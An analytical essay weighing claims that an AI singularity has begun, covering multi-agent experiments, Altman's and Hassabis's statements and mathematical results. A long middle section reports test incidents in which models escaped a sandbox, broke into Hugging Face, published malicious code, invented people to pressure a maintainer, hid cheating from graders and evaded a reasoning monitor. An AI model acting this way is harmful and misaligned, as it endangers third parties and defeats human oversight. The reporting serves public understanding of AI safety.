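A second set of experiments shows why the teams made poor use of what they knew. Agents had to rank 15 items by their usefulness to astronauts stranded on the Moon. One agent had NASA's explanations, and the others knew that it was the expert. The team's ranking still had 82% more error than the expert's. The other agents kept proposing compromises between the expert's ranking and theirs, and teams that compromised more did worse. Larger teams also fell further behind their expert, which suggests that a crowd of thousands might do worse still. Compromising did limit the damage from an agent instructed to sabotage the ranking.

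Discussion can help when agents hold different evidence, but they have to share it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five agents shared clues that pointed to the wrong candidate, and divided among them private clues that pointed to the right one. Agents that discussed the problem chose correctly 18% of the time, compared with 1% for a vote among agents that had not. But random guessing would have been right 25% of the time, and one agent with all the clues was right 92.5% of the time. The agents together mentioned all of their private clues in only 6% of cases.

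*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) concludes from earlier work that teams of agents tend to help when a task splits into parallel parts, and can do harm when each step depends on the last. It cites teams that designed new nanobodies (small antibody fragments). *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) stresses that members need shared objectives and complementary contributions. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi adds that a team can benefit from an outside check, such as a program that tests the agents' code, or from models that make different mistakes. Moltbook's design provided none of this except some variety in the models.

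### From a better team to a superhuman one

When Pappu and colleagues told their team of agents whom to trust, it did better than any of its members on Humanity's Last Exam, but it still got 64% of the questions wrong. To meet Bostrom's standard, a team would also have to far outperform companies and whole fields of science on many kinds of task. The negative results cover only models available by early 2026, mostly in small teams, and don't show whether a single model might become superhuman on its own.

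Agents can also coordinate well without becoming more intelligent as a group. The agents that De Marzo and colleagues studied on the wikis cooperated more than those that Li and colleagues tested on Moltbook. But sharing an answer only tells other agents what one of them has already found. This saves work, but it doesn't let the group solve harder problems than its most capable member already could. For the group's abilities to grow in the way that Evans and colleagues describe, later agents would have to build on shared answers to solve problems that none of them could have solved before.

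## How Altman and Hassabis use the word

Researchers could test the claim about Moltbook because it concerned what particular agents had done. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, have made claims that are harder to test because they depend so much on what the two men mean by "singularity". They describe a gradual change that people are already living through, whereas Good and Vinge meant a runaway process.

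### Altman's essay of June 2025

Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In physics, an event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can escape. The singularity lies further in. An astronaut crossing the horizon of a large enough black hole would notice nothing special. Taken literally, the metaphor means that humanity has not reached the singularity but can no longer avoid it.

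The essay's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The hardest scientific work is done. The insights behind OpenAI models such as GPT-4 and o3 "will take us very far".
2. Researchers use these models to find better algorithms and perhaps better hardware, which makes the next models better still.
3. Other loops add to the effect. AI earns money that pays for more data centres, and robots may eventually build more robots, chip factories and data centres.
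4. Intelligence and energy, which Altman considers the two basic limits on human progress, therefore become abundant in the 2030s.
5. People get used to each advance quickly, so living through the change feels "impressive but manageable".

Altman uses "singularity" to mean a period in which AI speeds up research, including research on AI, until it has transformed human life. It has no single starting moment, because it "happens bit by bit".

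The argument depends mostly on the claim that AI speeds up AI research. Altman calls this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and accepts that it differs from an AI system rewriting its own code unaided. He reports that scientists say AI has made them two or three times as productive, and adds that progress would be very different if they could do a decade's research in a year or a month (10 or 120 times as fast). Tripling researchers' productivity also doesn't necessarily triple a field's progress, since they still have to wait for experiments and computing time. By Altman's own figures, the feedback loop between AI and AI research was still fairly weak in mid-2025.

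In *Past the event horizon*, Kahn (2025) placed Altman among those who expect a slow takeoff and thought he might be right. Kahn's evidence was a program that had raised its score on a coding test from 20% to 50% by rewriting its own code, though it changed only the software around a language model, not the model itself.

Altman also writes that ChatGPT is "in some big sense" more powerful than any human who has ever lived. His reason is that hundreds of millions of people rely on it, so he is comparing influence, not intelligence.

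### How his predictions turned out

Altman attached years to three developments. For 2025 he named agents that do "real cognitive work", which was more a description than a forecast, since he wrote that they had already arrived. His description has held up well. Albergotti (2026) reports in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’* that in May 2026 Google presented Antigravity 2.0, a product that can build a computer operating system on its own for under $1,000.

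Altman thought 2026 would likely bring systems that "can figure out novel insights". He was right. By mid-November OpenAI had announced that its AI had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, meaning that a framework physicists use to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei has a mathematically rigorous version. The physicists in *Why SA physicists think AI is far from a theory of everything* (van Rooyen, 2026) expect quantum gravity to be a far harder problem for AI, but Altman had not predicted that AI would solve it.

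Altman wrote only that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. That forecast is unlikely to prove wrong, because factory robots have done such tasks for decades.

This record gives reason to take Altman's short-range forecasts seriously, although he had the advantage of knowing what OpenAI was building. It doesn't support the claim that a singularity has begun in Vinge's sense. If anything, it is slight evidence against that claim, because his ability to forecast what AI would do eighteen months ahead suggests that the world is still fairly predictable.

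### "In" the singularity in July, "on the eve" in December

Altman's statement of July 2026 was more offhand. He made it in a 70-minute interview on the *Relentless* podcast, released as "How to Start a Startup" (Morse, 2026). *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he said "we are now, like, in the singularity" and then added "This is the moment". He recalled that he and his colleagues used to discuss the singularity over lunch "in a very not-serious way".

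He did not say what he meant in any of the widely quoted remarks, so journalists supplied definitions of their own:

- ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained the singularity as a threshold at which AI can improve itself, setting off progress that may be hard to control.
- Quiroz-Gutierrez described it as AI that surpasses humans.
- The Jerusalem Post's *Sam Altman claims AI singularity reached, Technion expert says it is possible* defined it as the moment when AI becomes better than humans at generating results.
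- Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defined it as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution.

Altman's sentence is plausible on the last of these definitions, because AI was already helping people to build AI, but it is false if a singularity requires AI to surpass people at everything. IT之家's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼：人类已经进入了“奇点”时代* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites his 2025 prediction that AI would surpass human intelligence in every field by 2030. He probably did not think this had happened about four years early, so he was likely using "singularity" in a weaker sense.

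*Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Altman as saying on a podcast released on 6 December that "we are on the eve of the singularity". This contradicts his July claim that we were already in it, unless he meant something different by the word.

His fears had also changed. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Altman wanted a limit on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, so that they "can still understand and make good predictions about the future". Altman also said he was not very confident that nothing would go wrong for people if "we push the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). These remarks return to two of the classical criteria that he had played down in the essay.

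| Criterion | Essay, June 2025 | Interview, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines surpass humans at everything | Still to come; AI is smarter than people "in many ways" | Still to come; he wants a limit on how much smarter AI gets |
| Machines improve themselves | Present in "larval" form | The full version is still to come, and he wants limits on it |
| The future becomes unpredictable | Mostly dropped, though he finds 2035 hard to imagine | Restored, as something that limits could prevent |
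| Humans lose control | A problem to solve along the way | Restored, as a risk of AI that people cannot understand |
| Growth diverges mathematically | Dropped in favour of "one smooth curve" | No reported remark |
| Humans merge with machines | Kept, but slow and optional | He expects people to get smarter alongside AI |

If nobody had yet pushed the button, then even in December Altman did not believe that the singularity had begun by Good's criterion. His call for limits also assumes that people can still decide how far AI goes, which is hard to reconcile with the event horizon metaphor.

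### Hassabis's foothills

On 19 May 2026, Hassabis ended the opening presentation of Google's developer conference, I/O, with "We're at the foothills of the singularity". A few hours later he told Albergotti that "we debated it back and forth" beforehand, and that he interprets the singularity to mean "the era that we're in". As evidence, he said that agents were becoming useful, that "coding is starting to work properly", and that AI was speeding up parts of science and mathematics.

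Taken literally, this definition can't be false, because people are always in the era they are in. It also fits the metaphor poorly, since being in the foothills suggests that we haven't reached the mountain. A more useful interpretation is that Hassabis means the period in which AI develops into AGI. "Foothills" is then a forecast, which would be wrong if progress stalled well short of AGI. He thinks there is still a way to go. He told Albergotti that an AGI will have to understand the physical world and will almost certainly need to plan in images as well as text.

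On this interpretation, Hassabis does not claim that AI currently meets any of the six classical criteria. AGI only has to match humans, and all three of his observations concern AI's usefulness to people. He expects an enormous change, a hundred times greater than the Industrial Revolution according to IT之家, but a change of any size could leave people in control and able to foresee what comes next.

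Marcus calls the foothills remark "safer" than Altman's, and it is, because it commits Hassabis to less. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is more cautious still. Axios reports that he prefers the phrase "the AI exponential", which describes a rate of growth but not where it leads.

### What a gradual definition lets in

Much ordinary progress would meet Altman's definition. He writes that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", meaning the minimum that people expect. The same happened with electric light, air travel and the telephone. The science-fiction writer Terry Bisson argued in an editorial that "The Singularity has already happened" and that everybody missed it. He wrote that his mother's generation was born when people used fire for light and horses for transport, and died when no two cities were more than a long day's journey apart. Technology transformed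 their lives gradually, without any machine becoming more intelligent than they were.

Altman could reply that Bisson's example lacks the loop, since electric lights don't help design better electric lights. But as Crowcroft pointed out, such loops existed before AI, so the reply works only if the AI loop is much stronger. A gradual definition therefore needs a threshold, such as AI making AI research ten times as fast. Altman mentions a speed-up of that size in his essay but doesn't claim it has happened.

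There are still good reasons to think a real transition would look gradual from the inside. Altman asks readers to compare how a prediction of something close to AGI by 2025 would have sounded in 2020 with how those five years actually felt. People adjust their expectations as they go, so a change that looks abrupt in hindsight may have felt gradual at the time. Axios also points out that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside AI companies could take far longer to reach everyone else, because other companies have to reorganize their work and governments have to acquire expertise. The apparent normality of daily life is therefore weak evidence that no transition has begun.

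It also isn't evidence that something has begun, so anyone who says the transition is under way has to measure something. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that under Altman's version, people could treat each new capability as another sign that the transformation has arrived. They would then need to say what a year without a singularity would look like.

Gradual change is not necessarily safe, although "gentle" suggests both. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raised this objection in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, soon after Altman's essay appeared. He thanked Altman for publishing his thoughts, but accused him of trying to persuade people that everything will be fine when "the default is for everything to be not fine". Slow change gives people more time to react, but they could still lose control in the end. Altman conceded part of this in December, when he admitted doubts about full self-improvement.

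### How experts judged the claim

Because Altman hadn't defined the word, Marcus checked AI against four definitions: loss of control, Kurzweil's merger, an unforeseeable future and Good's ultraintelligent machine. He concluded that AI met none of them. He is clearly right about the merger, and his case on Good's definition is strong. His case that people can still foresee the future is weaker, because it rests mainly on his own impression and a post in which an entrepreneur dismissed talk of a singularity as public relations.

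Marcus also cites the job market, where employers that had boasted of replacing staff with AI were quietly hiring again. Some executives blamed AI's costs and limitations. This is good evidence that AI cannot do everything people do, but weaker evidence about self-improvement, which could speed up inside a few AI companies while other firms still needed more staff.

Marcus did not test the gradual definition, and he is closer to Altman on this point than his title suggests. He doubts there will be "a single magic moment" that later generations call the singularity. Altman doubts it too, but uses the word for the whole process. Much of their disagreement about July 2026 is therefore about whether a process without a decisive moment should be called a singularity. They also disagree about the facts, because Marcus thinks superintelligence will probably not arrive this decade.

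Other critics each judged Altman's claim by a single definition. Riemer and Peter used Vinge's and found that current AI neither improves itself nor exceeds human intelligence. Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself, which is not one of the six classical criteria. Altman could answer each of them that he had meant something else, but he would then have to give his own definition.

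Yaniv Romano, an associate professor at the Technion in Israel, told The Jerusalem Post that he interpreted Altman as saying AI "has become better than us at solving problems", and he thought there was good evidence for that. He cited a mathematics problem that ChatGPT had solved and that nobody without extensive training in such problems could have solved. That compares AI with non-specialists, which is a much lower standard than Good's. The Yang–Mills proof that OpenAI announced in November would meet a higher standard, because specialists had not found one either. But it is a result in only one field, and a machine could be better than people at solving problems without improving itself or escaping their control.

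Romano's remarks about checking AI's work give Altman's view more support. Models can generate thousands of results that would take the best mathematicians years to reach, he said, and verifying them takes even longer. AI companies employ top mathematicians to do this. Romano asked whom they would hire in ten or twenty years if every scholar had by then learned by letting AI do the thinking. In this way, people could gradually lose the ability to follow what machines were doing. This would be a route to something like Vinge's singularity, and researchers could track it by measuring how much of AI's output people can still check.

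Agreeing on a definition would not end the dispute. *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports on two South African experts who accepted the same test but reached different conclusions.

### Commercial motive

Many critics attribute such claims to what the speakers stand to gain. Marcus writes that making outlandish claims is practically part of a chief executive's job. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) describes many of Altman's statements as more like "hustles" or "pitches" than thoughtful attempts to talk about the future. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues more broadly that technology's "prophets" present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it.

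The circumstances in July fit this explanation. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public later in the year, according to IT之家. On the same podcast, Altman called some other companies' visions of the future "quite terrifying".

A speaker's motive affects how much a statement counts as evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the singularity, in some agreed sense, has begun. If there is a 90% chance that Altman would announce it if it had begun and a 60% chance if it had not, his announcement should raise the reader's estimate to about 14%. If he would be equally likely to announce it either way, the estimate should stay at 10%. A motive to exaggerate can therefore make his announcement useless as evidence, but it doesn't make the claim less likely than it was before he spoke.

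Altman's word is probably worth something, because he sees models before the public does. Axios reports that within days of the podcast, OpenAI was briefing officials in Washington on Astra, a more powerful model that the company said had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, a newsletter post by a supporter of faster economic growth, is sensible about the 2025 essay. It calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer" but still treats the essay as a serious attempt to inform as well as persuade.

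Motive also doesn't reliably predict who makes these claims. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, has as much to gain from excitement about AI as anyone, yet IT之家 reports that he dismissed talk of a singularity as mostly speculation. Marcus has a stake too, since his list of ten tasks comes from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, but that doesn't make his count wrong. O'Sullivan's explanation fits both Altman's enthusiasm in July and his plea for limits in December, but it would fit them equally well whether or not AI was about to start improving itself.

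## Musk's evidence: break-ins during tests and solved mathematics problems

Elon Musk repeated his claim within days of Altman's podcast, this time with evidence that people can check. "AI is already superhuman at many things," he wrote in late July, according to Axios. "We are in the Singularity." Live Science reports that he pointed to AI systems that had hacked into other organizations' computers and others that had solved open problems in mathematics.

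Quiroz-Gutierrez describes Musk's post as a reply to another post about recent advances, so Musk may not have chosen the evidence himself. He didn't define the singularity, just as he hadn't when he wrote about Moltbook in January. He also posted before most of the evidence existed. Anthropic and a British government institute disclosed further incidents over the following days, and AI's most famous mathematical results came between September and November. A claim that was premature in July could have become true by December, so it should be tested against the later evidence too.

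### What the models did

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on ExploitGym, which measures how well AI can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The models ran in a sandbox with no direct internet access. They found a previously unknown flaw in the software around them and used it to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, then broke in and took some of them. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the attack involved tens of thousands of automated actions over one weekend.

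According to OpenAI's later technical report, agents in separate test runs left notes for one another, and later agents built on what earlier ones had found. This is closer to collective intelligence than anything researchers found on Moltbook, but it would meet the definition only if the best single agent could not have got as far alone.

Anthropic searched its own records, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed on 30 July. Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations during tests. In August the company found a fourth case, which dated from January. The prompts in all four had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. Anthropic's fuller assessment in September describes three of the cases in detail:

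- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it could reach was real. It wrongly concluded that it was working in a complete replica, and it stopped attacking when it realized its mistake.
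- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company. It assumed that attacking was allowed because the company had the same name as the fictional target in the exercise.

The third set of incidents took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI staff ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs an agent took action against real people or organizations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

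The conditions differed in ways that matter for the argument about control.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but the agents got round the block | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Filters against hacking | Off | Off | Off |
| How the agents worked | In separate runs that shared notes | Alone | Mostly alone, though some reused accounts that an earlier agent had left |
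| How staff found out | An internal alert, after Hugging Face had announced the attack | A search of old records | An alert about unusual network traffic |

### Whether people lost control

When two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, they cited the Hugging Face case as a sign that AI can evade human control, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on the orders of the Secretary of Homeland Security. The break-in served more as an example than as the reason for the bill, because the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed anything. The bill's reporting rules exempt structured testing, so they would not have covered the break-in.

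OpenAI's own timeline is better evidence of a loss of control. Agents in training runs were leaving each other notes in May, and some had reached the internet without permission by 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity took down the service they had been using for their notes. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were online again the next day. They attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed something wrong on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

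Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it shut down the whole family of research prototypes. It finished by 23 July, except for one little-used version that it found and shut down on the 29th. Brian Jackson, the consultant who disputed Altman's claim, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that escaping the sandbox would be part of a singularity, but that the models were still pursuing a task people had set. By the criterion of control, a singularity requires people to try to stop AI and fail. OpenAI succeeded when it tried in July, but its ability to shut down the models was of little use during the eleven days before it noticed the problem.

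Crowcroft, the Cambridge professor, blames poor isolation. He told Live Science that there had been "incompetence on both sides", and that engineers routinely seal off risky programs. He and his colleagues designed a system that keeps confidential health-service data behind two firewalls, and Britain's financial regulator has tested automated traders in a sandbox for years. OpenAI's account supports him on this point, since its sandbox had an exit the company had not known about.

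He was less accurate about the attack itself. He called the logs "script kiddie automation", meaning the work of someone who attacks with other people's tools, and said the OpenAI system had accessed "no confidential stuff whatsoever". OpenAI has since reported that the agents found previously unknown flaws and downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face.

Poor isolation also explains only how the models were able to attack, not why they did. At AISI there was no barrier to escape, and every model had the same filters switched off. Yet Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs (21%), as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes, compared with one of 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. The numbers are small, and the two models may not have faced the same mix of tasks, but a gap this size suggests that behaviour depends on the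 model as well as on how well it is isolated.

Marcus objects on different grounds, pointing out that a person at OpenAI launched the test, which he calls "a drill". He argues that the break-in would not have happened with OpenAI's ordinary safeguards on, and that a system isn't uncontrollable if people had to help it this much. OpenAI's later experiments largely support him. When it ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT normally uses, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Its automatic reviewer would also have flagged many of the agents' actions.

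His argument is good evidence about products that people can buy. It is less reassuring about AI companies, which test their most capable models with the safeguards off to learn what the models can do. Based on its own case, AISI warned that harm may come from agents working inside research settings. Although a person started the test, nobody asked the models to attack Hugging Face.

### What the incidents show about recklessness

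In July, Anthropic took a view close to Crowcroft's, describing its cases as closer to operational failures because Claude's written reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation. By September it had changed its mind. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, editing what the model saw so that the setting looked more real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm to real people but attacked about as often. It stopped attacking only when it saw unambiguous evidence that the setting was real. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the task history were also much more likely to recognize that it came from a real system.

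Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, favouring whatever interpretation let it carry on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A belief that everything was simulated therefore can't fully excuse the behaviour. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in other companies' models.

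In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) calls the behavior in the AISI case "genie behavior", and the term fits the other cases too. A genie grants the wish as worded, whatever the consequences, and these models pursued the assigned goal by means that nobody had intended. Anthropic found no goals beyond the task in its four cases and no attempt to hide anything. In the AISI case, however, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone publicly challenged the malicious code. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to hide their cheating from the programs that graded them, though there was little sign that they had tried to deceive human reviewers.

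Riemer and Peter call the Hugging Face case a "gross failure of security governance" and object that talk of an agent "going rogue" excuses the engineers. As they point out, the model learned nothing from the break-in itself, but it had already been trained by then. OpenAI found that the prototype had been learning while agents were using the notes and the unauthorized internet access, and that cheating had become more common over the training runs. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program found a way to copy it, and was rewarded for the result during training. The engineers were therefore responsible both for the weak security and for unintentionally training the model to look for loopholes.

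The incidents also raise doubts about oversight that better sandboxes would not resolve. When Anthropic tested several kinds of monitor on its three main cases, it found that the filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. But a monitor designed to spot sabotage and extreme recklessness by reading the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. In a replica of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

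### Whether the attacks took superhuman ability

The attacks support Musk's word "superhuman" only if people could not have carried them out. Their recklessness is not a sign of superhuman intelligence, because a fairly ordinary hacker can also be reckless.

Finding unknown flaws and combining them into an attack takes expertise that skilled human attackers also have. The agents worked faster than any human team, but speed alone does not make a mind more intelligent in Chalmers' sense. Hugging Face's security staff, helped by open-source AI models, detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI contacted them about it.

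The agents also broke in partly because they were stuck. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their notes. The break-in is therefore a sign of persistence after failure. In other incidents, one model mistook the internet for a copy of it, another confused a real company with a fictional one, and a third failed to persuade a software maintainer to accept its code. An AI that surpassed people at everything would probably not fail in these ways.

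### What AI has solved in mathematics

The mathematical evidence is much stronger, though most of it came after Musk's post. The main result known in July was two months old. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. The model found arrangements with more such pairs than he had thought possible.

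Much larger results followed. In *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, the education writer Stefan Bauschard (2026) used several of them to argue that Musk's conclusion was right. He wrote it after a week in November when two of the results below appeared.

| When in 2026 | Problem | Who solved it |
|---|---|---|
| August | Ten long-open problems, from high-dimensional geometry to cryptography | An OpenAI model |
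| September | The Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down | OpenAI, with an AI model |
| October | A faster theoretical limit for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) | An OpenAI model |
| November | The existence half of the Yang–Mills problem in mathematical physics | An OpenAI model |
| November | The Riemann hypothesis, about how regularly the prime numbers are spread | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude |
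| November | VP versus VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of finding the ten August solutions at roughly $2,000. People then wrote up the solutions with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

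OpenAI's release on 6 October best shows how often such a model succeeds. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. The release contained 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of errors.

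The model therefore made publishable progress on about 9% of the problems. For a person, that would be astonishing, because specialists had left these problems open and nobody works on thousands at once. But Good's ultraintelligent machine must surpass people at every intellectual activity, and the release does not show how the same specialists would have done on the remaining problems with similar resources. The release shows that AI is superhuman at producing mathematics in quantity, but the Riemann hypothesis is better evidence about difficulty.

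Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. Mathematicians have a good estimate of how many primes lie below any given number, and the hypothesis strictly limits how far the true count can differ from that estimate. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had improved a related result but had not proved the hypothesis. The proof came three months later, on 20 November, and the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it the next day. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

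Alpöge and Claude together did what mathematicians had failed to do for 167 years, but this doesn't show that Claude could have managed without Alpöge. Bauschard quotes Yudkowsky as saying that for decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. A sign chosen in advance is stronger evidence than one picked afterwards, but people chose this one as a sign of dangerous ability, which is not the same as a runaway process.

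The form of the proof bears on another classical criterion, whether people can still follow what machines are doing. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) describes the proof as unreadable to humans. It consists of some 17 million lines of Lean code, and *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Alpöge told readers the argument took up more than 250,000 pages. Someone reading 50 pages a day would need almost 14 years to read it all. Mathematicians know that the theorem is true because a fairly small program checked the proof, but working out why it is true could take them much longer. Romano worries that people will lose the ability to follow AI's work. This is a mild version of that problem, because Alpöge can describe the main ideas and the checking doesn't rely on trusting Claude.

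Important mathematics problems remain unsolved. In late November, the Taiwanese outlet Yam News listed four of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize, as still wholly or partly open: P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, and the "mass gap" half of the Yang–Mills problem. AI may solve these too, so it would be unwise to base an argument against Musk on their remaining open.

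Other feats that look similar took less insight. In September the Anthropic engineer Steve Weis factored RSA-896, a 270-digit number that cryptographers had published as a challenge. The result was new but didn't require any ability that people lack. Bauschard explains that Claude's part was to adapt decades-old software to run on as many as 2,048 idle processors for ten days.

### From many things to everything

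The first half of Musk's statement is true. AI was superhuman at some things in July, and at more by December. But pocket calculators are superhuman at arithmetic, and Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. If being superhuman at many things were enough, the singularity would have begun decades ago. Modern models differ because a single one can do many tasks. The model family that worked on mathematics in August also helped a historian name the likely artist of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808 in 22 minutes. The range of tasks is wide and growing, but whether it shows that a singularity has begun depends on how much of human ability it covers.

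Seth, who requires AI to be good at everything, conceded in August that it was very good at coding and mathematical proofs. He told Live Science that it was still weak at common sense and at "doing things in the real world". On 24 July the best model scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI, which tests whether AI can learn new skills from unfamiliar visual puzzles. People generally score close to 100%. That result is evidence of what AI lacked when Musk wrote, but it is a poor guide to current models because it came before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Seth's point about physical work has held up better, because the mathematics AI did in the autumn does not make machines better at physical tasks.

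Mathematics may also be an unusually easy field for AI to excel in. A computer can check a finished proof, so developers can let a model try thousands of times and keep what works. Nobody can check a screenplay or a diplomatic strategy that way. An AI's success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence of other abilities than a person's would be, because people who are good at proofs usually have ordinary human abilities too.

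Riemer and Peter object that there is no single ladder of intelligence, because people and models work so differently. They argue that human intelligence belongs to a living body that has needs and learns continually by acting in the world, whereas a model has read more than a person could in a thousand lifetimes and has no stake in anything. In their view, AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is "hopeless at others any child can do". Marcus also calls intelligence multidimensional.

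Suppose, for example, that an AI scores 90 on a mathematics test and 30 on visual puzzles, while a person scores 20 and 100. The AI wins by 66 to 52 if mathematics counts for 60% of the total, but the person wins by 68 to 54 if it counts for 40%. The winner depends on the weights, and no fact about the world determines what they should be.

The objection applies to anyone who infers from the mathematics that AI has overtaken people in general. But it also applies to Riemer and Peter's own claim, in the same article, that current AI does not exceed human intelligence. If it makes no sense to ask whether AI or people are more intelligent, the answer can't be that people are. A better claim would be that AI does not exceed people at every task, which anyone can check.

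The ten tasks from Marcus's bet with Brundage offer a way to check such claims. Besides the Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries, they include drafting persuasive legal briefs that don't cite invented cases, mastering a new video game within hours, writing long programs without bugs, and converting published proofs into a form that a computer can check. Marcus thought AI could do at most two of the tasks in July, but he did not list which.

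Two of the ten look different by late 2026:

- **Converting proofs.** OpenAI's model did this for all ten of its August results, and Alpöge's proof is an enormous example. These were new proofs and not published ones, but there is little reason to think that older proofs are harder to convert.
- **Nobel-calibre discoveries.** There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so strict judges might refuse to count it. If it counts, AI has passed. The bet requires little or no human involvement, which may rule out the Riemann hypothesis, but the improved limit for matrix multiplication is a strong candidate.

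Adding both to Marcus's total gives at most four out of ten, unless models have mastered others since July. His claim that AI couldn't make great discoveries now looks wrong. The remaining tasks still support his broader claim that AI could not do everything the best people can, since nothing in the autumn's results suggests that it can write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Another old criticism, that generative AI only remixes what people already know, is now very hard to defend, as Bauschard argues.

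### Being good at the right things

Someone who agrees with Musk could reply that Seth and Marcus have set the wrong test. Good's argument requires a machine that is better than people at designing machines. Such a machine could start an intelligence explosion even if it wrote bad screenplays, and it might learn to write good ones after several rounds of redesign. On this view, machines become good at everything only at the end of the process, so a test that requires this would miss the beginning.

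This is a good reply, and it changes which evidence matters. Programming and mathematics have far more to do with AI research than most of Marcus's ten tasks, which have little bearing on it. Bauschard relies on this difference. He accepts that some individual results might fail, and rests his case on the pattern that AI is producing new knowledge and people are using some of it to build better AI.

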